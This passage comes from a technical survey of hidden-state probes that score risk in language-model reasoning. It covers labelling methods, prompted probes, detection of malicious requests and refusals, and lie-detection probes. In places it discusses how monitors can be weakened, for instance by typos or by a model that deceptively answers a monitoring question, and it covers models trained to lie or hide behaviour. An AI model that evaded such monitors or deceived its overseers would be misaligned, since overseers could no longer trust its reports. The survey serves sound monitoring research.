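The best input also depends on the label. Lu and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict whether the reasoning so far had gone wrong and not yet recovered. An earlier error still matters for this label, so averaging over the whole trace should do less harm. Across all steps, the whole-trace average came within 0.006 to 0.013 of their method. At the final step of Llama's traces, however, it scored 0.611, against 0.727 for their method. Their method also uses the first probe's score and a different training loss, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole gap.

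Reading only the last token can miss evidence spread over earlier tokens. The 2026 workshop paper *Before the Last Token* found this for prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

Results for sentences may not hold for longer steps. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 reasoning models, with four and eight billion weights, on hard mathematics problems, using steps of at least 400 tokens. In a step of that length, even the weighted average would give the last token only about 0.4% of the weight. A probe can also easily be given the hidden state from the wrong position. For about half of the traces in this study, the hidden state they used for the final step came from an earlier step. They acknowledge this and limit some of their conclusions because of it.

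For sentence-length steps, the weighted average is a reasonable default and the last token is a good simple alternative. For longer steps, testing both would be best.

### The layer

Lu and colleagues also trained their step probe at every second layer. The table shows AUROC, with the layer number in brackets.

| Model | Layer 2 | Best layer | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.827 | 0.880 (16) | 0.872 (30) |
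| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.811 | 0.867 (20) | 0.848 (26) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.899 | 0.933 (18) | 0.923 (30) |

The middle layers scored highest and differed little from one another. On Llama, every tested layer from 14 to 20 scored between 0.879 and 0.880. Layers near the end of the network scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower, so SAFE-PRO and the other heads that read the final layer probably lose only a little accuracy by doing so.

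The high scores at layer 2 are more surprising. Lu and colleagues attribute them to combining several tokens, which makes up for the weakness of each early-layer state. But a hidden state at layer 2 has been through only two rounds of attention and still mostly reflects the words themselves. If wording and position predicted much of the label, layer 2 would also score well, and so would a text baseline.

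It is best to choose the layer using the label that the head will predict. Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 because probes there were good at predicting whether the final answer was correct. They then used the same layers to look for the step at which a trace failed, though another layer might have been better for that task. It is also best to choose the layer on data separate from the test set, because picking the best of 15 layers on the test set makes the result look slightly better than it is.

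### Step labels from people and from stronger models

The choice of label matters more than the choice of layer because the label determines what the score means. The table compares five label sources by the work needed to label 1,000 traces of 20 steps each. The rollout figure uses the schedule from Subhnil and colleagues, and the branch figure assumes one safe and one unsafe continuation from every step.

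| Source of the label | Work required | What the label measures |
|---|---|---|
| People judge each step | 20,000 human judgments | Local error |
| A stronger model judges each step | 20,000 model judgments | Local error, according to that model |
| Rollouts from selected prefixes | About 96,000 continuations | Continuation risk |
| Pairs of safe and unsafe branches | At least 40,000 continuations | How one branch ended |
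| One outcome copied to every step | 1,000 outcome checks | How the trace ended |

Human labels come closest to marking local errors. Subhnil and colleagues note that process reward models trained on these labels learn whether each step is valid on its own. But at one minute per step, the 20,000 judgments would take about 333 hours. Having several people judge each step would take longer, but is often necessary because annotators can disagree about which step is wrong.

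Using a stronger model as the annotator is much cheaper. *AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SituationAfford, a dataset labelled this way. It covers 2,550 everyday situations, 7,506 potentially harmful requests and 15,011 traces of up to seven steps. GPT-4o gave each step two labels, 208,862 in total. One records whether the step follows coherently from the previous ones, and the other whether it relies on an action likely to cause harm. For example, a suggestion to answer a text message right away is harmful if the user is driving.

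GPT-4o judged each step from only the situation, the request and the steps up to and including that step, which suits a label for local error. A second model then checked these labels, and Adak and colleagues discarded traces with at least two rejections. This filter removes some mistakes, but it can also remove difficult cases and leave mistakes that both models make. Human annotators checked 150 whole responses but no individual step labels. Their agreement on the safety and helpfulness of those responses was only moderately high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

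Adak and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model with seven billion weights, not a risk head. On a balanced test set, it reached an F1 of 0.88 for coherence and 0.82 for safety. Because the test labels also come from GPT-4o, these figures measure how well the smaller model reproduces GPT-4o's judgments.

The grader did best on the first and last of the seven steps, with safety F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.93, and worst on steps 2 to 4, with scores of about 0.73 to 0.76. It sometimes accepted dangerous steps because they were fluent or sounded like ordinary instructions, and it missed the danger in a plan to hike along exposed ridges during a thunderstorm.

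Four process reward models built to judge reasoning had F1 scores of 0.58 to 0.68 for coherence on the same test set, but only 0.32 to 0.37 for safety. Labels for reasoning errors are therefore a poor substitute for labels for harm when training the head.

The step labels in the study by Lu and colleagues have a different bias, because they mix local error with the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them after learning whether the final answer was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model had to find the turning point and end the labels in an error state. Suppose two traces are identical through step 4, which makes a doubtful assumption, but only one reaches the right answer. An annotator who knows the outcomes has a reason to mark the assumption as an error only in the trace that fails.

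Lu and colleagues also discarded traces whose labels broke their rules, such as traces that reached a correct answer but ended in an error state. Human experts reviewed 5% of the remaining data and agreed with over 96% of the labels. This suggests that obvious mistakes are rare, but reviewers who start from an existing label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves.

### Labels from rollouts and branches

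Rollouts are the most direct way to estimate continuation risk. Subhnil and colleagues ran 8 rollouts each from the starting prompt, the first two steps and every second step after that, with 16 at some prefixes in a later pass. A 20-step trace has 12 such prefixes and needs at least 96 rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens each.

The resulting labels are still noisy. When the true chance of success is 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.099 with 8 rollouts, about as large as the chance itself, and 0.073 with 16.

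The sampling can also introduce bias. One rollout in each set always chose the most probable next token, while the others sampled at random. If random continuations fail 90% of the time, the expected risk estimate from 8 rollouts is 0.91 when the fixed rollout fails and 0.79 when it succeeds. The 4,096-token limit may make early prefixes look too risky, because the original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens. But a rollout that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument counts as a success, which makes the prefix look safer than its reasoning justifies.

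Labels that take more compute also don't guarantee an accurate head. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on rollout frequencies from failed traces that had been recoverable at the start. Its average absolute error was larger than if it had always predicted a zero chance of success. But this comparison favours the constant prediction. If the chance of success is 0 at seven steps out of ten and 0.5 at the other three, always predicting 0 gives an average error of 0.15, while always predicting the true average, also 0.15, gives 0.21. A probe trained to estimate averages can therefore have a larger error than the constant prediction even if it has learned something useful.

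Branch labels, which Cai and colleagues use, need fewer continuations but distort the risk by balancing safe and unsafe endings.

### What a head learns from copied outcome labels

Copying one outcome label to every step is by far the cheapest method, and the result of training on such labels can be worked out exactly. Consider all the training steps at which the head receives the same input $h$. Suppose $B$ of them come from bad traces and $G$ from good ones. The head must give all of them the same score $r$, so together they add

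$$-B\log r - G\log(1-r)$$

to the loss. The derivative, $-B/r + G/(1-r)$, is zero when

$$r = \frac{B}{B+G}.$$

The best score for a hidden state is the average outcome label among steps with that state. Each trace counts once for every such step, so longer traces count more.

For example, suppose the training data contain one bad trace of 20 steps and one good trace of 5 steps, and the head can't distinguish any of their hidden states. Then $B$ is 20, $G$ is 5, and the head learns a score of 20/25 = 0.8, even though only half of the traces are bad. Such a difference in length is realistic, since Subhnil and colleagues report that trace length helps predict whether the answer is correct.

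One remedy is to average the loss within each trace first, which gives each step of the bad trace a weight of 1/20 and each step of the good one a weight of 1/5. The two traces then have equal total weight, and the head learns 0.5.

But averaging within each trace can cause the opposite error. Suppose the two traces share their first three steps and then diverge, and the hidden state identifies each prefix exactly. One trace ended badly and the other ended well, so the best estimate of the risk after step 3 is 0.5. Counting every step equally gives this estimate, because each trace contains that prefix once. Averaging within each trace gives (1/20) / (1/20 + 1/5) = 0.2. Counting steps equally is therefore right when the hidden state identifies the prefix, and trace length distorts the resulting estimate only when the head can't distinguish between different prefixes.

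Each outcome label is a single draw that comes out bad with probability $q(s)$, the continuation risk at the prefix $s$. With unlimited data, the score therefore becomes

$$r(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,q(s) \mid h\,],$$

where the average covers all prefixes that produce the hidden state $h$, weighted by how often they occur among the training steps. Subhnil and colleagues prove the equivalent result for labels that record correct answers. If the hidden state keeps everything in the prefix that helps predict the outcome, the score equals the continuation risk. They did not test whether it does, and they point out that one token at two fixed layers may leave some of this information out.

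The result also assumes that the head can give each state its own best score, which a linear head usually can't. But if a linear head has a free constant $b$ and no penalty on its weights, its average training score still equals the average label. In the example, that average is 0.8, so the long bad trace would still raise the scores overall.

Finally, the training traces have to come from the same model and the same kinds of problems that the head will be used on. If another model wrote the traces, the head learns how that model's continuations tend to end.

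### Training on whole-trajectory labels with TRACES

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative to copying the label uniformly. The system monitors AI agents that use tools over many turns, and its training data have one label, safe or unsafe, for each complete trajectory. A separate observer model, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B, reads the trajectory. At each of the agent's actions, TRACES takes the observer's hidden state from layer 30 or 32 and compares it with eight learned patterns. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of its inputs so far, then updates the risk score.

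An observer makes it possible to monitor an agent whose internals are inaccessible. But the observer's hidden states depend only on the text and the observer's own weights, so they can't provide any information about the agent's computation that is missing from the text. The observer also has to process the whole trajectory, so this method saves much less compute than a head that reads the agent's hidden states directly.

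Early steps of an unsafe trajectory are often harmless, so TRACES gives them little or no weight. For step $t$ of $T$, the weight of the "unsafe" label is

$$w_t = \left[\frac{t/T - \rho}{1-\rho}\right]_+^{\gamma},$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. The setting $\rho$ determines when the weights start to rise, and $\gamma$ determines how sharply. All steps of safe trajectories have the label 0 and equal weight. Other parts of the loss make the final score match the trajectory's label and encourage later steps of unsafe trajectories to score higher than earlier ones.

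Li and colleagues compared this with copying the label to every step. On ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent trajectories, copied labels led to early warnings in 86.9% of unsafe trajectories, compared with 41.4% for TRACES. But the precision of early warnings was only 56.6% with copied labels, compared with 75.9% for TRACES. They also measured ranking by averaging the AUROC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each trajectory. The average was 0.742 with copied labels and 0.779 with TRACES. With a test set of about 200 trajectories, this gap could be due to chance.

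The high number of false alarms didn't recur on a second benchmark, ASSE-Safety. The head trained on copied labels gave fewer early warnings there (27.1% compared with 39.2%), with almost the same precision. But it again ranked partial trajectories worse, this time by a much wider margin (0.671 compared with 0.803). The results therefore support the more careful training method, mainly because of its better ranking.

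Li and colleagues define the score as the probability that the whole trajectory will be unsafe, but the weights push it below that probability early on and above it later. Suppose all trajectories have ten steps, the true risk is 0.5 throughout, and the weights rise linearly after the first two steps ($\rho = 0.2$, $\gamma = 1$). A head trained only on the prefix part of the loss would then learn a score of 0 at step 2, 0.22 at step 3 and 0.69 at step 10. This has little effect on the AUROC results, which compare trajectories at the same fraction of their length, but it does affect a warning system with a fixed threshold. It may partly explain why TRACES raised fewer early alarms on ATBench.

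### Why outcome labels don't identify local errors

A head trained on outcome labels can at best estimate continuation risk, because the labels don't indicate which step is faulty. For example, if the fault in a failed trace were at step 7 instead of step 2, every label would be the same.

A correct step can have a high continuation risk, like step 3 in the pens example. Conversely, if a model often makes a particular arithmetic slip but always corrects it later, the ideal score just after the slip is close to 0, even though the step is false. Adding more outcome labels would only make the head fit these scores more closely.

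A sudden change in the score might still help locate an error. In the example about pens, the continuation risk jumps from 0.05 to 0.70 at the false step. If the head estimates continuation risk correctly, its expected score after the next step equals its current score, so a large jump means that the step turned out much better or worse than expected. The cause could be an error or a valid choice of method that the model can't carry through. Subhnil and colleagues used the largest drop in predicted success to find the step after which a trace could no longer recover, but this method did worse than a rule based only on the trace's length.

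## What does telling the model to look for risk add?

The heads in the previous sections read whatever hidden states the base model produces while it reasons. Prompted probing first asks the model a question, then reads the hidden state. Cai and colleagues' system, SAFE-PRO, also asks a question, but it asks the user, after its head has scored the step.

### Reading the state after a question

To score one reasoning step this way, a monitoring system would do the following:

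1. Take the prefix up to the end of the step.
2. Add a short question or instruction, such as "Does the last step contain a mistake? Answer yes or no."
3. Run the model over the added tokens.
4. Read the hidden state at the last added token, just before the model would answer.
5. Give that state to a head trained on states from the same position.

The model never has to write its answer, because the head replaces it.

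The pen example shows why this might help. Step 2 ends with the false claim that four packs cost 6 euros. A plain head reads the hidden state at the end of that sentence, where the model is about to start step 3. The next words might be "The change is" whether or not 6 is correct, so representing the mistake at that position would do little to help the model predict them. After the question, the next word should be "yes" or "no", and predicting it well requires comparing 6 with 4 × 2. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) gives essentially this explanation, and suggests that the prompt makes the model gather information about the concept and place it at the last token.

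The question put to the model should match the label. At step 3 of the same trace, "Does this step contain a mistake?" and "Will this reasoning reach a wrong answer?" have different correct answers, because local error and continuation risk differ there.

### Where the instruction goes

An instruction placed before the reasoning can change the reasoning. If the prompt warns about arithmetic mistakes, the model may write "8 euros" in step 2, and the head would have no error to find. This may help the user, but it makes the two heads hard to compare, because they score different traces with different error rates.

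An instruction added after the step, or suffix, can't affect anything before it, since each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, but it would affect the next step if it stayed in the context. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) avoid this in *Latent Undertow* with a side copy, which they call a KV-cache fork. A transformer stores two vectors per token in each layer, called keys and values, so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones without recomputing them. The system runs the suffix on top of this stored computation, reads the hidden state at the end, and deletes the suffix's entries so that they don't affect what the model writes next.

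A third option is to replay a finished text with an instruction in front of it. This changes all the text's hidden states, so the model has to process the whole text again. Tillman and Mossing tested putting an instruction both before and after the passage. This worked slightly better than putting it only after, but it takes much more compute when there are several kinds of risk to check. For a 1,000-token conversation and ten risks with 30 tokens of instruction each, the model has to process about 10,300 tokens. With the instruction only at the end, all ten checks can share one pass over the conversation, for a total of 1,300 tokens. Tillman and Mossing still need that shared pass because they convert the conversation to plain text first. A side copy of the original conversation would need to process only the 300 instruction tokens.

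The savings are larger for a reasoning trace, because a head scores it many times. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, the trace has 40 steps of 30 tokens each, and the suffix has 30 tokens. Rereading the prefix and suffix at every step would mean processing 33,800 tokens, but with a side copy the suffixes add only 1,200 tokens.

That is still as many tokens as the trace contains. The delay is shorter than this suggests, because the model processes all 30 suffix tokens at once but writes its own tokens one at a time. David and colleagues measured a delay of less than 4 milliseconds per suffix on Llama-3.1-8B when handling one request, and 71 to 135 milliseconds when handling 32 requests together. If the same delay occurred at each of 40 steps, it would add less than 0.2 seconds for one request and about 3 to 5 seconds for 32. The suffix also uses a few megabytes of memory per request. A plain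 head avoids nearly all of this delay and memory use, so a suffix is worth adding only if it improves the scores enough to justify them.

*AERIC* (2026) uses the phrase "prompt-conditioned" for something different. Its monitor for harmful dialogue adds no instruction and forbids any extra pass through the model. Part of its score comes from subtracting a stored summary $p$ of the user's prompt from the current hidden state $h_t$ and applying a linear head:

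$$r_t = w \cdot (h_t - p) + b = w \cdot h_t - w \cdot p + b.$$

The term $w \cdot p$ is the same at every position in a response, so subtracting it can't change how the head ranks the steps of a single trace, but it can make scores for different prompts easier to compare. The whole monitor slowed generation by 2.34% in one test, compared with 79.40% for a separate guard model that checks the text as it appears.

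### Prompted probes against plain probes and direct questions

Tillman and Mossing compared the main alternatives on hidden states from a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, detecting wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their prompted probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of a yes/no question, taken from a layer about three quarters of the way through the model.

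One alternative was a plain probe at the end of the passage. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its dictionary had about 512,000 features, of which roughly 64 were active at each token. The method took each feature's highest value in the passage, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on them. The last alternative was to ask the model directly and compare its scores for "Yes" and "No", which required no training.

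The prompted probe beat the plain one, by the most when there were few labelled examples. With more labels, the prompted probe and the autoencoder probe performed about equally well, and every kind of probe could beat the direct question. The direct question did especially badly at detecting the model's own wrong answers, where all the probes were much better. Otherwise the direct question was a strong baseline, so it is a sensible choice when labels are scarce.

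The advantage in data efficiency matters for risk heads because labels for individual steps are expensive. The autoencoder is a poor substitute in small projects, since Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on another 7.7 billion. However, it adds less computation while the monitor runs because it needs no second pass through the model.

They also tested whether probes trained on English passages worked on other languages, and whether probes carried over between conversations and other text. In all four tests, prompted probes did at least as well on unfamiliar data as plain probes that had matched them on familiar data. The autoencoder probes did worse than plain probes in two of the tests.

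The factual questions are the closest of these tasks to judging correctness, but a probe could do well on them by recognising questions that GPT-4o can't answer, without judging the particular answer. The model answered each question five times, and Tillman and Mossing kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, so all five answers to a question have the same label. Wrong reasoning steps are different, because a model can make a mistake in one attempt and avoid it in the next.

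Tillman and Mossing also doubt that the question brings out much knowledge that the model had not already represented. An autoencoder probe can only collect information already in the hidden states, yet it did about as well as the prompted probe with enough labels. This suggests that a prompt mainly helps by gathering scattered evidence in one place. If so, prompting might lose part of its advantage against a head that averages over the whole step.

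Prompting also creates a risk that plain heads avoid. A model that has learned to hide unsafe behaviour might recognise the monitoring question and answer it deceptively. Tillman and Mossing raise this possibility, although they think their results on wrong answers show that it isn't yet a problem. Those results are weak evidence about deception, because a wrong answer need not be deceptive.

### What a fair comparison needs

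Besides adding a question, Tillman and Mossing's prompted probe reformats the conversation and reads a later position than their plain probe does. An experiment therefore needs a control with a neutral suffix of the same length to show that telling the model about risk is what helps.

David and colleagues show how much a neutral suffix can help. They used a linear probe to detect malicious messages to Llama-3.1-8B. With a threshold that flagged 1% of benign messages, the ordinary probe caught 97.4% of the malicious ones, but only 85.4% after they added a few common typing errors to each message. They then appended a generic suffix of about 30 tokens and retrained the probe at the end of the suffix. The new probe caught 99.3% of the clean malicious messages and 98.7% of those with errors. In a separate test on datasets not used in training, the suffix raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5%.

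A typo rotates the hidden state at the altered token by 43° to 56° on average, but less than 15% of that effect remains ten tokens later. Adding a suffix therefore lets the probe read the hidden state at a position less affected by the typo. A neutral suffix might also help at the end of a reasoning step, where the last token is often a punctuation mark or a line break that may vary for reasons unrelated to risk. Only a gain beyond what the neutral suffix produces can be credited to the word "risk".

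The second control is to train a new head for each suffix, using the same examples and labels. The state after a question differs from the state at the end of a step, so a head trained on end-of-step states could fail on it even if it contains more useful information. Retraining only the head for the risk question would bias the comparison in favor of that question.

An experiment also needs the model's own yes/no answer as a baseline. In most models, the score for each possible next token is the product of a weight vector for that token and the final hidden state $h$, after some rescaling. The comparison between the two answers is therefore

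$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h.$$

The model's direct answer is already a linear probe, with weights that come from the model's vocabulary instead of from risk labels. A head trained on the same state can learn these weights or better ones if it has enough data. If the head does no better than the direct answer, there is no reason to train it. Tillman and Mossing included this baseline and found that combining the answer with the probe's score did not substantially improve on the better of the two.

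### Which part of the instruction helps?

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, supply the missing neutral control. They tested a series of suffixes of similar length, each designed to add a single ingredient to the one before. All the suffixes begin with "CRITICAL REMINDER". One continues with an irrelevant fact about the ocean, and another asks the model to read the message carefully. The full version tells the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign.

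They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B and trained new probes for each suffix. For each test, they left one dataset out of training entirely and checked whether the probes could detect its malicious requests. Nine of the 13 datasets contained malicious requests, and they compared all nine with the same set of benign requests.

The table gives the average change in AUROC compared with no suffix, on a 100-point scale. The columns for individual models use a linear probe at the last token. The final column averages the gains for four probes that combine many positions, across all three models and two layers in each.

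| Suffix | What it tests | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Probes using many positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | Does any extra text help? | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 | +0.92 |
| Read carefully | Is paying attention enough? | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 | +1.18 |
| Make a decision | Does deciding help without a fixed answer format? | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 | Not tested |
| Classify by grammar | Does an unrelated criterion work? | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 | Not tested |
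| Classify by length | Does another unrelated criterion work? | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 | +1.38 |
| Classify as A or B | Do the labels need any meaning? | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 | +1.21 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | Does naming the real criterion help? | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 | +1.25 |

The full suffix improved AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the exceptions were small, and gains tended to be largest where the plain probe had been weakest. On Llama, for example, AUROC rose from about 81 to 91 on two of the hardest datasets. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a probe that already scores 98 can gain at most two points.

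For the linear probe, asking the model to classify seems to matter more than what the classes mean. The suffix with the meaningless labels A and B did about as well as the one that named malicious and benign requests. David and Fomin conclude that the classification format produces the gain in ranking. But the two unrelated criteria differed by 3.6 points on Llama, almost as much as the gain from the full suffix. With only nine datasets, the exact wording may matter more than their conclusion suggests.

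The comparison with the neutral "read carefully" suffix shows a smaller and less certain benefit. David and Fomin report that classification suffixes won 38 of 52 comparisons, with a 0.06% probability of doing at least that well by chance. That probability assumes the comparisons are independent, but they include both the A/B suffix and the full suffix on the same datasets. Each suffix won 19 of 26, and the same one-sided test gives about a 1.4% probability of at least 19 wins by chance. Even this figure treats the three models' results on the same dataset as independent.

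One dataset, Mosscap, also makes the neutral suffix look worse than it usually is. Mosscap is a collection of attempts to override a model's instructions, and on Llama the neutral suffix lowered AUROC there from 82.8 to 63.4. On the other eight datasets, the neutral suffix raised AUROC by an average of 1.9 points and the full suffix raised it by 4.2, so nearly half of the full suffix's apparent benefit on those datasets came from adding a suffix of any kind.

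For probes that combine many positions, asking the model to classify the request added almost nothing. The full suffix improved these probes by 1.25 points on average, and the neutral one by 1.18. David and Fomin report that adding a suffix beat having none in 110 of 120 tests of these probes, but two of the five suffixes in that count don't ask for a classification. The count is therefore good evidence that adding some text helps, but not that the text has to mention risk.

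The gain also depends on the type of probe, so a result for one type shouldn't be used to predict the gain for another. In Gemma's main layer, the average gain across the five suffixes was 4.5 points for a probe that picks out the strongest signals from many positions, but only 1.7 for one that learns how much weight to give each position. In Qwen's main layer, no probe gained more than 0.9 points on average.

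Naming the real criterion mattered much more when few false alarms were allowed. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Llama's linear probe caught 30.9% of malicious requests without a suffix, 22.5% with the A/B suffix, and 50.5% with the full suffix. Gemma's caught 17.8%, 35.3% and 42.0%. Qwen's gained about four points with either suffix. A risk head that interrupts the model needs a similarly low false-alarm rate, so naming the risk is a sensible default even if it barely changes AUROC. The exact gains are uncertain because a small number of benign cases determines the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

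It is unclear whether these findings apply to reasoning errors. As David and Fomin note, asking for a classification might make many properties easier to read, or it might only activate the model's existing training to recognise harmful requests. They could find out which by using the same suffixes with an unrelated property. They also don't compare the probe with the model's own answer, so their experiment lacks the third control.

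### Questions about lies and correctness

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests a case where the model's own answer may be deliberately false. After a model responds, Cooney et al. ask it whether it lied and train a probe on the hidden state at its yes/no answer. The training examples include models that confess and models that continue to lie. Of the several wordings tested for the question, "did you lie?" worked best.

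On models told to lie by a prompt, this probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest responses), while an ordinary probe that averaged over the tokens of the response reached 0.85. On 13 models that had learned hidden behaviours through training, this probe fell to 0.65 and the ordinary probe to 0.52. That gap suggests the follow-up question helps with more realistic lies, but it may come from where each probe's threshold fell, since both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models and so ranked the responses equally well.

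The two probes also used different training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the question. A separate test does support the idea that the question helps. When Cooney and colleagues prompted models to hide what they knew about a user's gender, the follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the ordinary probe was close to chance.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used shorter inputs that look more like reasoning steps, including statements about cities and equations with one to three operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52". Telling the model to assess correctness changed the direction that a linear probe learned, and could improve how well probes transferred to other fact-recall tasks. The directions were much less reliable when judging a statement required the model to calculate and keep track of intermediate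 results.

This suggests that a question will help more with some steps than others. The model may be able to check a remembered fact easily but be unable to check a long calculation in the few tokens of a suffix. Letting the model reason before it answers might help, as Cooney and colleagues allow for their reasoning models, but it would add many more tokens at every step.

### How much evidence is there for individual steps?

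There is very little evidence on what telling the model to look for risk adds. Tillman and Mossing score whole passages, David and Fomin whole requests, and Cooney and colleagues whole responses. None of these experiments adds the same risk question after every step of a trace and compares the result with a neutral suffix.

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) ran the closest test in *What Am I Missing?*, using partial solutions to mathematics problems. At intervals, they told the model to write a question that would test its latest step. A second model, usually another copy of the first, answered the question, and the first model used the answer to rewrite the step.

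The probe feeds two hidden states from the final layer, one from before the question and one from its end, into a small neural network with a middle layer of 64 units. Before seeing the second model's reply, the network predicts how often continuations after that reply will reach the correct answer. It therefore estimates one minus the continuation risk after an intervention, not local error.

Luo and colleagues report that the two states together predicted correctness better than either state alone. This is encouraging because the difference between the states could show how the question changed the model's assessment. But the published figures don't isolate the effect of adding the later state. For the smallest model, an older probe that used only the earlier state explained 60% of the variation in correctness, while the new probe, which used both, explained 80%. The new probe also had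 nearly twice as many examples and a different training target.

The prediction error for that model hardly changed, falling from 0.049 to 0.048. "Variation explained" is one minus the ratio of this error to the variation in the labels. That variation doubled from 0.122 to 0.243 in the newer test set, so nearly the same error gave a higher score. For the model with four billion weights, the error fell by about half, from 0.073 to 0.037, but the same differences in training make the cause uncertain.

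The probe's scores were only weakly related to correctness in the final experiments, with rank correlations of 0.21 to 0.33 across four models. Luo and colleagues also report Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of a predicted probability. These range from 0.121 to 0.157 for the Qwen3 models in the main results, and from 0.195 to 0.209 in the appendix. The appendix scores are worse, and close to the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would get.

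There was also no neutral suffix and no text baseline. These omissions matter more here than with a fixed instruction, because the model writes a different question each time. A question about whether the packs cost 6 or 8 euros reveals a possible mistake in plain words. The hidden state at the end of that question might help only because it summarises those words, in which case a text classifier could use the same information.

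Acting on the score didn't reliably improve the answers. When a process reward model helped choose which steps to check, 51.4% of the cases selected for an intervention were already wrong. When the probe selected cases at fixed intervals without the reward model, the share was 29.7%. Interventions repaired some wrong answers but damaged some correct ones, and accuracy in the selected cases rose by only 0.22 percentage points with the reward model and fell by 1.31 without it.

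## How accurately do probes predict harmful answers and wrong steps?

Most published accuracy figures come from plain probes, which read the hidden states without adding a question. Many of these probes predict whether a reasoning model will refuse or comply with a harmful request. Others predict errors in mathematics and planning, where the main alternative is the process reward model.

### Will the model refuse?

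Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared a linear probe with several monitors that read the text. They used five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and three standard collections of harmful requests (StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench). Every request is harmful, so a safe answer is a refusal.

The model wrote a trace for each request. Chan and colleagues cut the trace off after every sentence, had the model answer from each shortened version, and labelled the answers with the benchmark's classifier. The 313 StrongREJECT requests gave 10,263 labelled examples for the smallest model, s1.1-7B.

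These labels record what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning at that point. Continuation risk instead assumes the model keeps reasoning. If the model drafts dangerous instructions and later rejects them, a label between those two points could be "unsafe" even though the continuation risk is low.

The probe is a logistic regression on the final-layer hidden state, compressed to 50 numbers, at the end of each sentence. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for detecting refusals on new requests, with s1.1-7B as the base model. The last row is calculated from the share of refusals.

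| Method | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the trace | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Benchmark's harmfulness classifier reading the trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained for this task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Always predicting a refusal | 42.5 | 39.2 | 49.7 |

In the revised version of the paper, the probe beats the best alternative by an average of 13 points. Chan and colleagues attribute most of this lead to what they call performative reasoning, in which the trace consistently contradicts the final response. For example, the model might write in its trace that a request is illegal and should be declined, then give full instructions in its response.

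People also found the task hard. Seven graduate students read 60 traces and reached an average F1 of 57 without seeing labelled examples and 52 after seeing them. Some relied on the length of the trace or on words like "illegal", which were poor predictors.

F1 depends on the threshold as well as on the ranking, and the harmfulness classifiers came with thresholds meant for a different task. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't depend on a single chosen threshold. It is roughly the average precision as the threshold drops from catching almost no refusals to catching all of them, and random guessing scores about the share of refusals in the data. By this measure, the probe loses its lead on the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scoring 52.7 and 54.2 against 53.2 and 61.1 for the best text classifier. The probe's F1 was still 12.3 and 5.6 points higher on those models,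 so that advantage probably comes from a better threshold.

ModernBERT is the fairest comparison in the table because it was trained on labels for the same task, but it is a weak baseline. On StrongREJECT it did barely better than always predicting a refusal, and on SORRY-Bench it did worse. The examples come from only a few hundred requests, so a large text classifier could easily memorise them. A better text baseline might close much of the gap.

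### How much is settled before the reasoning starts?

Chan and colleagues also used the probe to predict the final answer from part of the trace. Its F1 rose roughly in a straight line, from about 50 with the prompt alone to between 75 and 80 with all of the reasoning, so the probe reached more than half of its final score before seeing any reasoning.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examines that head start in four reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. It uses 2,500 harmful requests and 6,750 harmless ones, and counts an answer as a refusal if at least three of four guard models classify it as one. Its probe is a logistic regression on the final-layer hidden state of the first token in the trace.

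The probe predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.840 to 0.948. Pooling harmful and harmless requests raised the range to 0.897 to 0.971, partly because a probe can then do well just by telling the two kinds of request apart. Probes at earlier positions were weak through most of the request and improved sharply near its end.

As a control, Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first word of the trace. It scored 0.499 to 0.601 on the pooled requests, so the choice of first word doesn't explain the result. But the hidden state at that word also summarises the whole request, which the control wasn't given. A text classifier given the request might do as well as the probe.

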